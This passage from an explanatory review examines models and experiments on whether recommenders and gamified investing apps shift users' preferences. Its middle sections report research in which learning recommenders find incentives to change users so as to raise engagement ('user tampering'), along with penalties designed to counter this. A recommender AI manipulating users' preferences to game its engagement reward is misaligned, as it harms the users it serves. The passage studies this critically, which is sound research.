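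A model can combine exposure with a baseline. In Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, a reader has an opinion $o_t$ between −1 and 1, and each article takes a position $p_t$ of −1 or +1. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current one and the article. Since the weights add up to 1, the rule can be rewritten as

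$$o_{t+1} - o_t = \alpha\,(o_0 - o_t) + \gamma\,(p_t - o_t)$$

which is mere exposure plus hedonic adaptation. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and a neutral reader sees only articles at +1, her opinion settles at $0.1/0.11 = 0.91$. If the articles then stop and only the baseline term remains, half of the change disappears in about 69 steps. Because she starts neutral and the pull back is weak, she goes most of the way to the extreme, but a stronger pull would stop her much earlier. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), which also gives users an innate opinion, one of the simulated policies lets opinion swing away and then brings it back to within a set distance of where it began.

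### Habit stock, and whether tastes need to change at all

Economists usually model repeated consumption with a habit stock, a running total of past consumption in which older consumption counts for less. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used one in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In discrete time, the stock $S$ follows

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is tonight's consumption and $\delta$ is the share of the stock that fades each night. Utility depends on both $c$ and $S$. The psychological basis is addiction, which Becker and Murphy describe in terms of reinforcement and tolerance. With reinforcement, past consumption raises the value of having more now. With tolerance, the same amount gives less satisfaction than it used to.

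Suppose a user's utility from watching $c$ cooking videos tonight, after allowing for her time, is

$$U = (1 + 0.1S)\,c - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

If she considers only tonight, she watches $c = 1 + 0.1S$ videos. A new user has $S = 0$ and watches one. With $\delta = 0.2$, her stock builds up to 10 and she settles at two videos a night. The site then offers a reward worth 0.5 per video. Over the following weeks she rises to three a night and her stock reaches 15. When the reward ends, she drops to 2.5, then drifts back towards two, closing half the gap in about a week. If she had instead stayed away for ten nights after settling at two, her stock would have fallen from 10 to about 1.1, and she would have watched roughly one video on her return.

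Becker and Murphy assume a more far-sighted person, who knows that watching videos tonight will make her want to watch more tomorrow. She would cut back today if she expected the price to rise next month. This is a strong assumption about video site users, who may well not notice a habit forming.

Her taste for cooking videos seems to have grown, but Stigler and Becker's 1977 case for stable preferences offers another explanation. They argue that a person who listens to a lot of music doesn't acquire a new taste for it. The listener wants what they call music appreciation, which she produces from listening time and accumulated skill. Past listening has made her better at producing it, so an hour of music now gives her more, while her utility function stays the same.

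The habit formula can be read either way. If we treat utility as a function of tonight's videos alone, it changes from $c - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$ when she is new to $2c - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$ when her stock is 10. When she is new, she gets 0.5 from one video and 0 from two, so she prefers one. When her stock is 10, she gets 1.5 from one and 2 from two, so she prefers two. Her ranking has reversed, which looks like a preference shift. But if we write utility as a function of both $c$ and $S$, the same formula covers both nights, and only her stock $S$ has changed.

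Since the algebra is identical, no record of her choices could settle which description is right. The vector models can be redescribed in the same way, because we can always write a preference that depends on viewing history as a fixed preference over videos and histories together. The disagreement is about what counts as the same option. Stigler and Becker would say that a cooking video is a different good for a novice and for an expert. The definition of a preference shift that holds information, prices and presentation fixed allows experience to vary, so her reversed ranking counts as a shift. This convention seems more useful for studying software, because a site can build up a user's experience, and if we treated that experience as an input to a fixed function, its effect would never count as a preference shift.

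Her choices alone also don't show whether the habit is good for her. If we subtract $0.2S$ from her utility, a larger stock makes every evening a little worse. A user who considers only tonight still watches $1 + 0.1S$ videos, because tonight's choice can't change the stock she already has, so her viewing record is the same with or without the subtraction. But with it, her utility at two videos a night is 0, down from 0.5 when she was new.

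### Boredom and satiation

Many people want a thing less after having a lot of it. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this with a satiation level $s_t$ that rises with each exposure and fades in between. Leaving out random noise, the model is

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = b - \lambda s_t$$

where $u$ is 1 if the user has just seen the item and 0 otherwise, $b$ is her enjoyment when the item is fresh, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly satiation spoils it. With $b = 3$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, four showings in a row give her 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the site then leaves the item out twice, the next showing is worth 2.3. For a set of equally good items with the same satiation pattern, the best policy is to rotate through them.

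The formula keeps $b$ fixed, so satiation is a temporary change around a stable taste. A researcher could still mistake it for a lasting change. If she asks a user to rank videos right after an evening of watching cookery videos, cookery may have fallen in the ranking even though the user's usual taste for it has risen over the year.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user's boredom depends on video quality. Each night her attention span halves and then rises by the quality of the video, and her watch time is attention multiplied by quality. If quality stays constant, attention settles at twice the quality, so a site that halves the quality of its videos ends up with a quarter of the watch time. The numbers are only an illustration, but in this model a site's operators have some reason to consider future watch time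 as well as tonight's clicks.

Familiarity and boredom can both affect how much someone likes the same item. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), an earlier paper by the Ex2Vec researchers, cites an analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, in which liking generally rose over the first exposures and later fell. One explanation is that people first get used to a stimulus and later tire of it. On the music service Deezer, the chance that someone played a song from a new album followed the same pattern. For classic rock, it fell from the start, presumably because listeners already knew the songs.

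### What the models predict when exposure stops

The models differ on what happens when a user keeps seeing an item she mildly dislikes and when that item disappears from her feed.

| Model | Repeated showing of a mildly disliked item | After exposure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | She dislikes it more | Her preference stays where it is |
| Mere exposure | She comes to like it | Her preference stays where it is |
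| Operant conditioning | Depends on whether it beats her recent average | Her preference stays where it is |
| Hedonic adaptation | The item has no effect | She returns to her baseline |
| Habit stock | She wants it more, if she consumes it | The extra desire fades with the stock |
| Satiation | She enjoys it less each time | Her enjoyment recovers |
| Ex2Vec | Her interest may rise before it falls | Her interest returns to its starting level |

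In the models of biased assimilation, exposure and conditioning, only recommendations can change a preference, so preferences stay fixed once the recommendations stop. There is some reason to doubt this, because it follows from what the models leave out rather than from evidence that tastes acquired this way are permanent. Dean and Morgenstern suggest adding internal processes that change preferences without any recommendations.

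A break from the site is therefore informative, but a short one could mislead. In the first few days, satiation wears off, and the user may want cooking videos more than she did on her last evening. A habit would take longer to fade, and a change in her baseline would remain after both had gone. Researchers need to measure preferences several times during the break to tell the three apart.

### Tests on real users

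In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether ratings stay fixed. Participants recruited online read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each one from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to rotate through the five series or to read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups saw the same comics, so if tastes were fixed, their average ratings should have matched.

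Ratings were higher under rotation for three of the series, by 0.57 points for a liberal political series, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for a family one. The session took less than half an hour, so ratings can depend on what came before even over a short period. This is evidence against treating a user's ratings as fixed, but it can't establish a lasting preference shift, because nobody measured the participants' tastes again later. Satiation could explain the overall result.

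Leqi and colleagues also found that people who read comics daily gave higher ratings when each series came in a block, while lighter readers preferred rotation. If this holds up, it suggests that one formula won't fit everybody. But the comparison among daily readers involved only 17 people in one group and 16 in the other. The differences ran the same way in all five series, though a few generous raters in one group would produce the same pattern. The confidence intervals may understate that risk because they came from resampling individual ratings rather than people.

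Sguerra and colleagues fitted their model to the listening records of Deezer users, for songs released in August 2022. Each user starts at some distance $d_0$ from a song, and every play at an earlier time $t_j$ brings the song closer:

$$d(t) = \max\Big(d_0 - \lambda \sum_j (t - t_j + k)^{-1/2},\; 0\Big)$$

The constant $k$ keeps very recent plays from counting too heavily. Interest is highest at a middle distance, so with repeated plays a listener can come to like a difficult song and tire of an easy one. Playing a song changes only the distance to that song, which answers the objection about the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

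The model predicted whether a user would listen to most of a song at a given exposure with 64.3% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. That is only modestly better than the 59.9% scored by assuming she will do whatever she did last time. The model also provides little evidence about what happens after listening stops, because the researchers took the rate of forgetting from earlier work on memory instead of estimating it from their data.

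In the raw records, interest rose and then fell for songs that people heard at least 17 times. Part of the fall may come from the researchers grouping songs by how often each user heard them in total, since people tend to stop playing a song when they tire of it. The data also can't separate the effect of hearing a song from other reasons for replaying it, such as the song being played at parties.

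More recent work has a similar difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) models users who choose repeatedly between two options. The chance of picking the first is $h(R)$, where $R$ is its share of past choices, weighted by how intensely the user chose each time. The researchers estimate the curve $h$ from simulated and real data, assuming only that it never slopes downwards, so the model cannot represent users who get bored with an option and become less likely to pick it.

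The model also treats all users as identical, which makes it easy to mistake differences between people for change within a person. Suppose half of a site's users pick comedy 80% of the time, the other half pick it 20% of the time, and nobody's taste changes. Someone who has picked comedy eight times out of ten almost certainly belongs to the first half and has about a 0.8 probability of picking it next time. For someone who has picked it twice out of ten, the probability is about 0.2. The estimated curve would therefore slope steeply upwards, as if past choices had strengthened the preference. This is a good way to predict choices, which is the authors' purpose, but it can't identify the effect of repetition.

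*MEMOIR* (2026) measures how the categories, ratings and novelty of users' Amazon reviews change from one period to the next, and concludes that changing preferences are a dominant pattern. It does not attribute the changes to recommendations.

Another recent approach is to simulate the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a language model simulated 50 people browsing a film site that recommended only action and horror. The simulated people came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages. Simulation is a convenient way to try out a design, but the language model may have been trained on text about the exposure effect, so its agreement with the theory is weak evidence about people.

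Dean and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2024 and found that most of it tries to anticipate or control the effects of recommenders, while much less of it measures them. The newer papers do not change that balance much. Of the models in the table, the habit stock probably has the best support outside the laboratory, since economists have estimated versions of it from cigarette sales and, more recently, from an experiment on phone use.

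## Would a learning system come to shift its users' preferences?

Under biased assimilation, a video site can get near-perfect ratings by picking any video a user mildly likes and showing it forever. Even if no designer planned it, a program that learns by trial and error could try something close to this policy, record higher engagement and do more of the same.

According to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The user base may change because people with unusual tastes leave the site, or because those who stay come to want different things. Either change makes the site's predictions more accurate, but only the second is a preference shift.

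Some preferences are also more profitable than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*: a site may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with neutral ones. Suppose a site has thousands of good cooking videos and twenty good ones about canals. A canal enthusiast would run out within a week or two, so over a year the site would get more clicks from her if she came to prefer cooking.

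An incentive like this need not affect what the program learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the program behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the program would learn the behaviour it rewards more often than by chance, given enough capacity and experience. When the incentive exists and which training methods reveal it are therefore separate questions.

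### A decision process in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe a recommender's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and a reward function that scores each move. The program looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps. A myopic system maximises only the next reward ($H = 1$), while a long-horizon system maximises the sum over many steps.

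The reward function in this standard model never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of conditions the user's mind can be in, and each condition $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state and the user's next condition, so an action can change the user as well as the page.

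In this model, $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the user judges an outcome, including her beliefs and moods. If she tires of cookery after a long evening of it, $\theta$ could change without any preference shift in the strict sense. Results about $\theta$ therefore do not automatically apply to preference shifts.

Once the reward function can change, someone has to decide which version should score each action. A recommender trained on clicks settles this by default, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Its total reward is

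$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

where RT stands for "real-time". If the system changes the user at step 3, the changed user supplies the score from step 4 onwards. The incentive to change her arises because the subscript on $R$ changes when she does.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original self. The rewards per step are:

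| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The system scores -100 for the first conspiracy theory, because the original Bob hates it, and 100 for each later one. After two steps its total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. After three steps its total is 100, compared with 30, so influencing Bob gives the higher total from the third step on. After ten steps the totals are 800 and 100.

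Those ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 if all of them are judged by Bob's original preferences, and 1,000 if all are judged by his later ones. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They also apply the same numbers to an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. The arithmetic can therefore be used to identify an incentive to change someone, but not to determine whether the change is bad for them.

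The example's result depends on numbers the researchers chose for illustration. If conspiracy theories scored only 5 per step with the converted Bob, converting him would never raise the total score. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 means the same to Bob before and after his conversion, which philosophers dispute. Adding up clicks makes the same assumption, because each click counts as 1 both before and after.

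Theorem 1 in the same work generalises the example. It covers a finite process without randomness, in which a user has two possible reward functions and one action switches her permanently from the first to the second. Suppose that, after the switch, some policy earns a long-run average reward that is higher, by a fixed margin, than that of any policy that leaves her unchanged. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will switch her.

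Shifting a user's preferences can benefit the system because it loses reward once, when it makes the switch, and gains at every later step. Suppose that Bob's conversion is permanent and that a conspiracy theory then earns the system 11 per step, 1 more than it used to earn by doing nothing. The system is 110 behind after the first step, draws level at step 111 and is ahead from step 112. If the horizon is long enough, even a very small gain per step makes up for the initial loss.

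But the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real program may never find. It could also require a longer horizon than any company uses. And if a user's tastes drift back to a baseline, as in models of hedonic adaptation, the system has to keep giving up reward to change her, and may never gain enough to make up for it.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

A one-step horizon would protect Bob, since the system would count only the loss of 100, but it would not protect a reader from clickbait, Carroll and colleagues' counterexample. The following figures are invented. A reader who trusts a news site clicks on a clickbait headline with probability 0.3 and on an honest one with probability 0.2. Once clickbait has disappointed her, she clicks on any headline with probability 0.1.

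A myopic system shows clickbait on the first night because clickbait brings 0.3 expected clicks and an honest headline brings 0.2. Over ten nights it gets 0.3 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.2 expected clicks, whereas honest headlines would have brought 2. A system that plans over two nights starts with an honest headline, because following it with clickbait brings 0.5 expected clicks, whereas starting with clickbait brings only 0.4. If it makes a new two-night plan every evening, it never shows clickbait. If its accounts close on a fixed date, it shows clickbait on the final night.

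The reader has lost trust in the headlines, which is a change in her beliefs, and her tastes may be the same as before. This still harms her, and a longer horizon reduces the harm. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and they cite a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen as evidence that this worked.

But a longer horizon makes other kinds of influence possible. An addictive habit may take weeks to form, so a system that plans one evening at a time can't learn a strategy of building one. A system that plans over several months can, and it also has time to make up for what it loses while the habit forms. An operator who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore end up encouraging addiction.

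Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon removes the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues reason that changing users can improve only future performance, so a truly myopic learner has no incentive to do it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, diagram a single decision in which the action affects the user's state, which then affects the reward. In that diagram, the incentive exists even with one step.

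Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a step. If a step is one headline, the reader has barely changed by the time she clicks. But the first few videos in an evening's feed can change what she clicks on later that night, so if the whole feed is one step, a system scored on the evening's total can raise its score by influencing those later clicks.

The remaining disagreement is about the word "incentive". Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence users whenever every optimal policy changes the user, compared with a system that does nothing. A myopic system that shows clickbait meets this definition. Farquhar and colleagues would class the reader's disappointment as a side effect, because the system gains nothing from it. Their narrower definition helps find the cause of a problem, but the broader one is better for predicting what will happen to users.

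It is also hard to make a learner myopic. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a program plays repeatedly against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next one by 1, so it gives up some reward now for more later, much like changing a user. They trained the program on its present reward alone, which should have taught it never to cooperate. With ordinary training, it almost never cooperated.

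They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. Each copy still learned only from its present reward, but the copies that had invested earlier tended to have higher scores when the worst were replaced.

Q-learning, another method, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, and it failed without any such selection. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. The program usually repeated its last move, so its data came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which pays 0, and defecting after defecting, which pays −0.5. It therefore estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection, although defecting always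 pays more at the time.

A company that trains its recommender on immediate clicks, then keeps whichever version had the best engagement over the quarter, has added a selection step. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case. Choosing among a few versions a year is much weaker selection than population-based training, but it works in the same direction.

### What simulated recommenders learned

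Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. Its readers become more interested in any topic the site puts at the top of the page, and they use the site more if they like what they see. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed earlier, faster and further.

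Accurate recommenders might cause more drift simply because they keep showing people their favourite topics, so the researchers compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Population-based training still produced more drift above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Some drift was certain because the researchers had built it into the simulated readers, so the experiment shows only that a change in the training method can increase drift.

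In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a standard Q-learning algorithm on a simulation of a simple media site. The algorithm learned to change the simulated users' content preferences through its recommendations and to exploit the change. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues is the most detailed of these early studies. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, much as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. At each step, the recommender picks a mix of content and the user chooses an item from it, usually one close to her preferences. Her preferences then drift towards ones she expects to be easy to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory. A user who sees mostly one kind of item expects more of it, so her preferences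 tend to move towards it.

The researchers built in an incentive to shift users' preferences. Users choose more consistently, and so engage more, when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, and the effect is much stronger at 270. All users start near 130 degrees, and most drift towards 80 when shown random content. Moving them to 270 takes longer but brings more engagement.

The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, then trained each again with a penalty on preference shifts. They scored each recommender's chosen items against three different sets of preferences. The figures are totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

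| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but the value of what users chose, judged by their initial preferences, fell from 1.99 to −0.08. On average, they would originally have been indifferent to what they chose. A dashboard that tracked only engagement would show a clear success. The value fell because users' preferences rotated. Someone who moves from 130 degrees to 270 has turned 140 degrees, and the cosine of 140 degrees is −0.77, so she now loves things she would once have strongly disliked.

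The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far. This is further evidence that a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

The penalty compares a recommender's effect with "safe shifts", the researchers' term for changes in preference that they are willing to trust. They used two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. The other, which they call the natural shift, is how her preferences would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised system is rewarded equally for items the user likes now, items she would have liked at the start and items she would have liked after random recommendations.

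With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30% to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues nevertheless describe as slight. Its engagement was then lower than that of the myopic recommender without a penalty. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily. The penalised system also had the highest total across the three scores, but it was trained on exactly that total, so this is weak evidence that its users were better off.

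Both baselines have weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The initial-preferences baseline penalises a system for introducing someone to music she comes to love, and a system that optimised for it alone would act to keep her tastes fixed. The random feed, which stands in for a user who could survey everything available and make up her own mind, also influences people, and nothing guarantees that the tastes it produces are good. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

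### Could a real site use this method?

A real site can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a model could infer them from logs. They generated 10,000 runs of ten steps each, trained a neural network on 7,500 of them and checked it on the rest. They gave the network the pages, the users' choices and the formula that links preferences to choices, but not the preferences themselves.

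They then trained the penalised long-horizon recommender entirely on this model and tested it on the original simulated users. It scored 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences, close to the results of training on those users directly. The model was less reliable for auditing. It estimated that the long-horizon recommender without a penalty would score 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but an auditor relying on the estimate would have greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

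The logs also made it easier to learn how people's preferences develop under a random feed, because in half of the runs, 80% of the pages showed random content. A commercial site would have much less data of this kind.

The simulation also has more basic limits. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. Their simulated users have to pick something from every page, so they can't close the app when the feed turns to things they dislike. Real users can, so a system may lose them if it tries to shift their preferences by 140 degrees. The study is good evidence that a system can learn through ordinary training to exploit an opportunity of this kind, but it doesn't show how often such opportunities exist.

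These simulations date from 2020 to 2022, and their simulated users follow simple formulas. Companies were already using long-horizon training by then. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved performance on real users. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still called it an open question whether deployed recommenders learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

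A company could test this by randomly assigning new users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then comparing the two groups' preferences away from the site.

### Removing the incentive or capping the shift

Farquhar and colleagues propose to leave users' preferences alone by changing how the system calculates its score. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and users' preferences are one of their examples. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the score excludes any extra reward the system would get by changing the user's preferences.

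They illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary system pushes them in. The new objective scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

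The researchers then applied the method to the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. They tried three defaults: fixed preferences, preferences under random recommendations, and a slight natural strengthening of each reader's preference for their favourite topic. All three slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

None of them stopped it, however. Readers on this site become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept recommending the same topics. Removing the incentive protects users only if their preferences are stable, meaning that ordinary recommendations made without that incentive are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure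 from many sides, but stability is hard to prove. If the models of mere exposure are right, tastes in entertainment may be less stable.

Krueger and colleagues had tried the simpler remedy of rotating recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in their small game but not on the simulated news site. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, rotation at first reduced drift by slowing learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and drift ended up higher.

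A limit on the shift itself would apply whatever caused it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose a rule of this kind, called bounded influence. They compare the user's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, using some measure of distance $d$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

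$B$ is a budget for total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap on influence at each step, intended as a speed limit. They have not tested the rule or specified the distance, the limits or the baseline.

As written, the formulas would not quite serve their purpose. Suppose a user's taste for cookery is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there under the baseline, and the cap is 0.1. The system could raise her taste to 0.4 in one night, because the cap limits the size of the gap, not how fast it opens. If the gap then stayed at 0.1, it would use up a budget of 3 in 30 steps, so even a change she welcomed would eventually break the rule. A system that tossed a coin and pushed her to either 0 or 0.6 would meet both limits, because her expected taste would still be 0.3. Capping the change in the gap from one step to the next would fix the first problem, and measuring distance before averaging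 would fix the last.

Choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational ones. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction.

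## Do investing apps change how much risk people want?

People's appetite for risk is easier to measure than most preferences. Researchers can ask people to choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with known odds, or ask how willing they are to take risks. Investing apps also record every purchase, so researchers can compare the risks people take in an app with the risks they say they want.

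In the expected utility formula, a taste for risk is part of $U$. Suppose an investor values a final sum of $m$ pounds at $\sqrt{m}$, so each extra pound matters less to her than the one before. A safe fund will leave her with £100, while a risky share will leave her with either £170 or £40, with equal probability. The fund is worth √100 = 10 to her and the share is worth (√170 + √40)/2, or about 9.68, so she buys the fund, even though the share pays £5 more on average.

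If she came to value money in proportion to its amount, she would buy the share, and her preferences would have changed. But, as with the cooking videos, she could also buy it because her beliefs, what she notices or the rewards had changed.

### Notifications, points and a £10 prize

In a 2022 survey of 3,000 people, the FCA found that users of apps with more notifications, prize draws and similar features traded more often and were more likely to buy products that may have been too risky for them. A survey can't show that the features caused this, so Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues ran an experiment for the FCA with 9,140 people in the UK (*Digital engagement practices*, 2024). They randomly assigned each person to a plain trading app or to one of four versions that each added one feature.

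Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, and divided them among six company shares and three funds. They could then trade for five minutes while prices moved unpredictably around a rising trend. Each trade cost 2% of its value. Participants could also leave the trading screen and earn a penny for every short code they copied correctly. The best plan was to invest everything at the start, stop trading and copy codes.

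People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Notifications about price movements, which popped up every 15 seconds, added 1.5 trades, or 11%. Points linked to a £10 prize draw added 1.6 trades, or 12%. Each purchase had a 70% chance of earning points, and more points meant a better chance of winning. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of successful traders had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades.

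The prize can hardly explain the extra trading. A place in the draw was worth about 0.1p on average, so trading 12% more would have added about 0.01p. Each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, or 0.05p on a 50p stake, so 1.6 extra trades cost about 0.08p. People may have overestimated their chances of winning or enjoyed collecting points, and either could happen without a change in their attitude to risk.

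Gathergood and colleagues also measured risk in two ways, with different results. At the end of trading, people with the plain app had 30% of their shares in the riskiest investments, and none of the features raised this proportion significantly. But the proportion of trades in those investments, which was 36% with the plain app, rose by 3.5 percentage points with notifications and by 2 points with the prize draw. People may have bought and sold risky shares more often without ending up with more of them. Final holdings are probably a better guide than trades to how much risk people want. The notifications also mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk shares, so they could have increased risky trades just by drawing attention to those shares.

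The main exception was people under 35, who finished with riskier portfolios under every feature except flashing prices. Notifications and the prize draw also increased the number of trades more among women than among men. People with low financial literacy responded more than others to flashing prices and the leaderboard. The researchers compared many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The result for younger people deserves a follow-up, but it comes from five minutes of trading with the features still on the screen.

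The Ontario Securities Commission, Canada's largest provincial investment regulator, had already tested points and lists of popular stocks (OSC (2022)). It gave 2,430 people $10,000 in play money, and those who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than the control group. The points were worth at most 8 cents. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger than theirs because trading in the Canadian experiment was free. If so, people still respond to the cost of trading while they collect points, as they would if their preferences were stable.

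Studies of real brokers' customers found effects in the same direction as the experiments. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moss in which notifications about 5% price movements raised trading on the American app Robinhood by 25% immediately afterwards. They also cite Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, who found that customers of a large broker traded with more leverage, meaning larger positions for the same money, after notifications. That effect was largest among younger, male and less experienced investors, whereas in the British experiment women's trading responded more. In both broker studies, people were responding to a recent prompt, which could have worked by drawing their attention, without changing how much risk they wanted.

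### When there is a game to win

Hüller, Reimann and Warren (2023) make the boldest claim in *When Financial Platforms Become Gamified, Consumers’ Risk Preferences Change*. In six experiments with a total of 3,766 participants, people made substantially riskier choices when an investment app included game elements. The researchers attribute this to the game giving people a second goal, which is to win.

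The app now has a leaderboard, and the investor who preferred the safe fund will come first if the risky share does well. Coming first would add 1 to her utility, and she has a one-in-two chance of it, so the share's expected utility is 9.68 + 0.5 = 10.18, and she buys it. She still values money at $\sqrt{m}$. Once she has won, she can gain no further bonus, so she goes back to the fund.

Hüller and colleagues also found that people stopped taking extra risk once they had reached the game's goal. The paper's title is accurate if "risk preferences" means the choices people make while playing. But the game added a reward, so the riskier choices are not evidence that people's preferences changed. The researchers also say their results support suspicions that gamified platforms can be addictive. That seems to go too far, since the extra risk-taking stopped when people reached the goal.

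A leaderboard does not always increase trading, either. OSC's *Gamification Revisited* describes a second Canadian experiment, which randomly assigned 3,509 people to a plain trading simulation or one of four versions with social features. The median participant took about 12 minutes. People who saw a leaderboard made about 2.5 fewer trades (14%) than those in the plain simulation. People in the middle of the ranking traded more than those at the top or bottom, perhaps because the leaders were protecting their position and those at the bottom had given up. But trading also affects rank, so this explanation is uncertain. All the stocks were about equally risky, so the experiment could not measure how much risk people wanted.

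In the same experiment, people who saw posts from other traders did 12% more of their trading in the stocks those posts promoted. Among people who could see and copy the trades of a "high performing" user, the increase was 18%. Participants had little other information about the stocks, so they may have followed the tips because they believed them.

*Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance* (Broihanne, 2023), a study for the French financial regulator, reduces this problem by telling participants the exact odds. 366 students in Strasbourg each received €22. In each of 16 rounds, they chose how much of their money to put in an asset that gained 6% or lost 4% with equal probability. The rest earned nothing. The experiment had seven versions, each run over two sessions, with about 50 students per version. The added features appeared only after the fourth round.

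| Version | Average % in the risky asset, rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–16 | Change in points |
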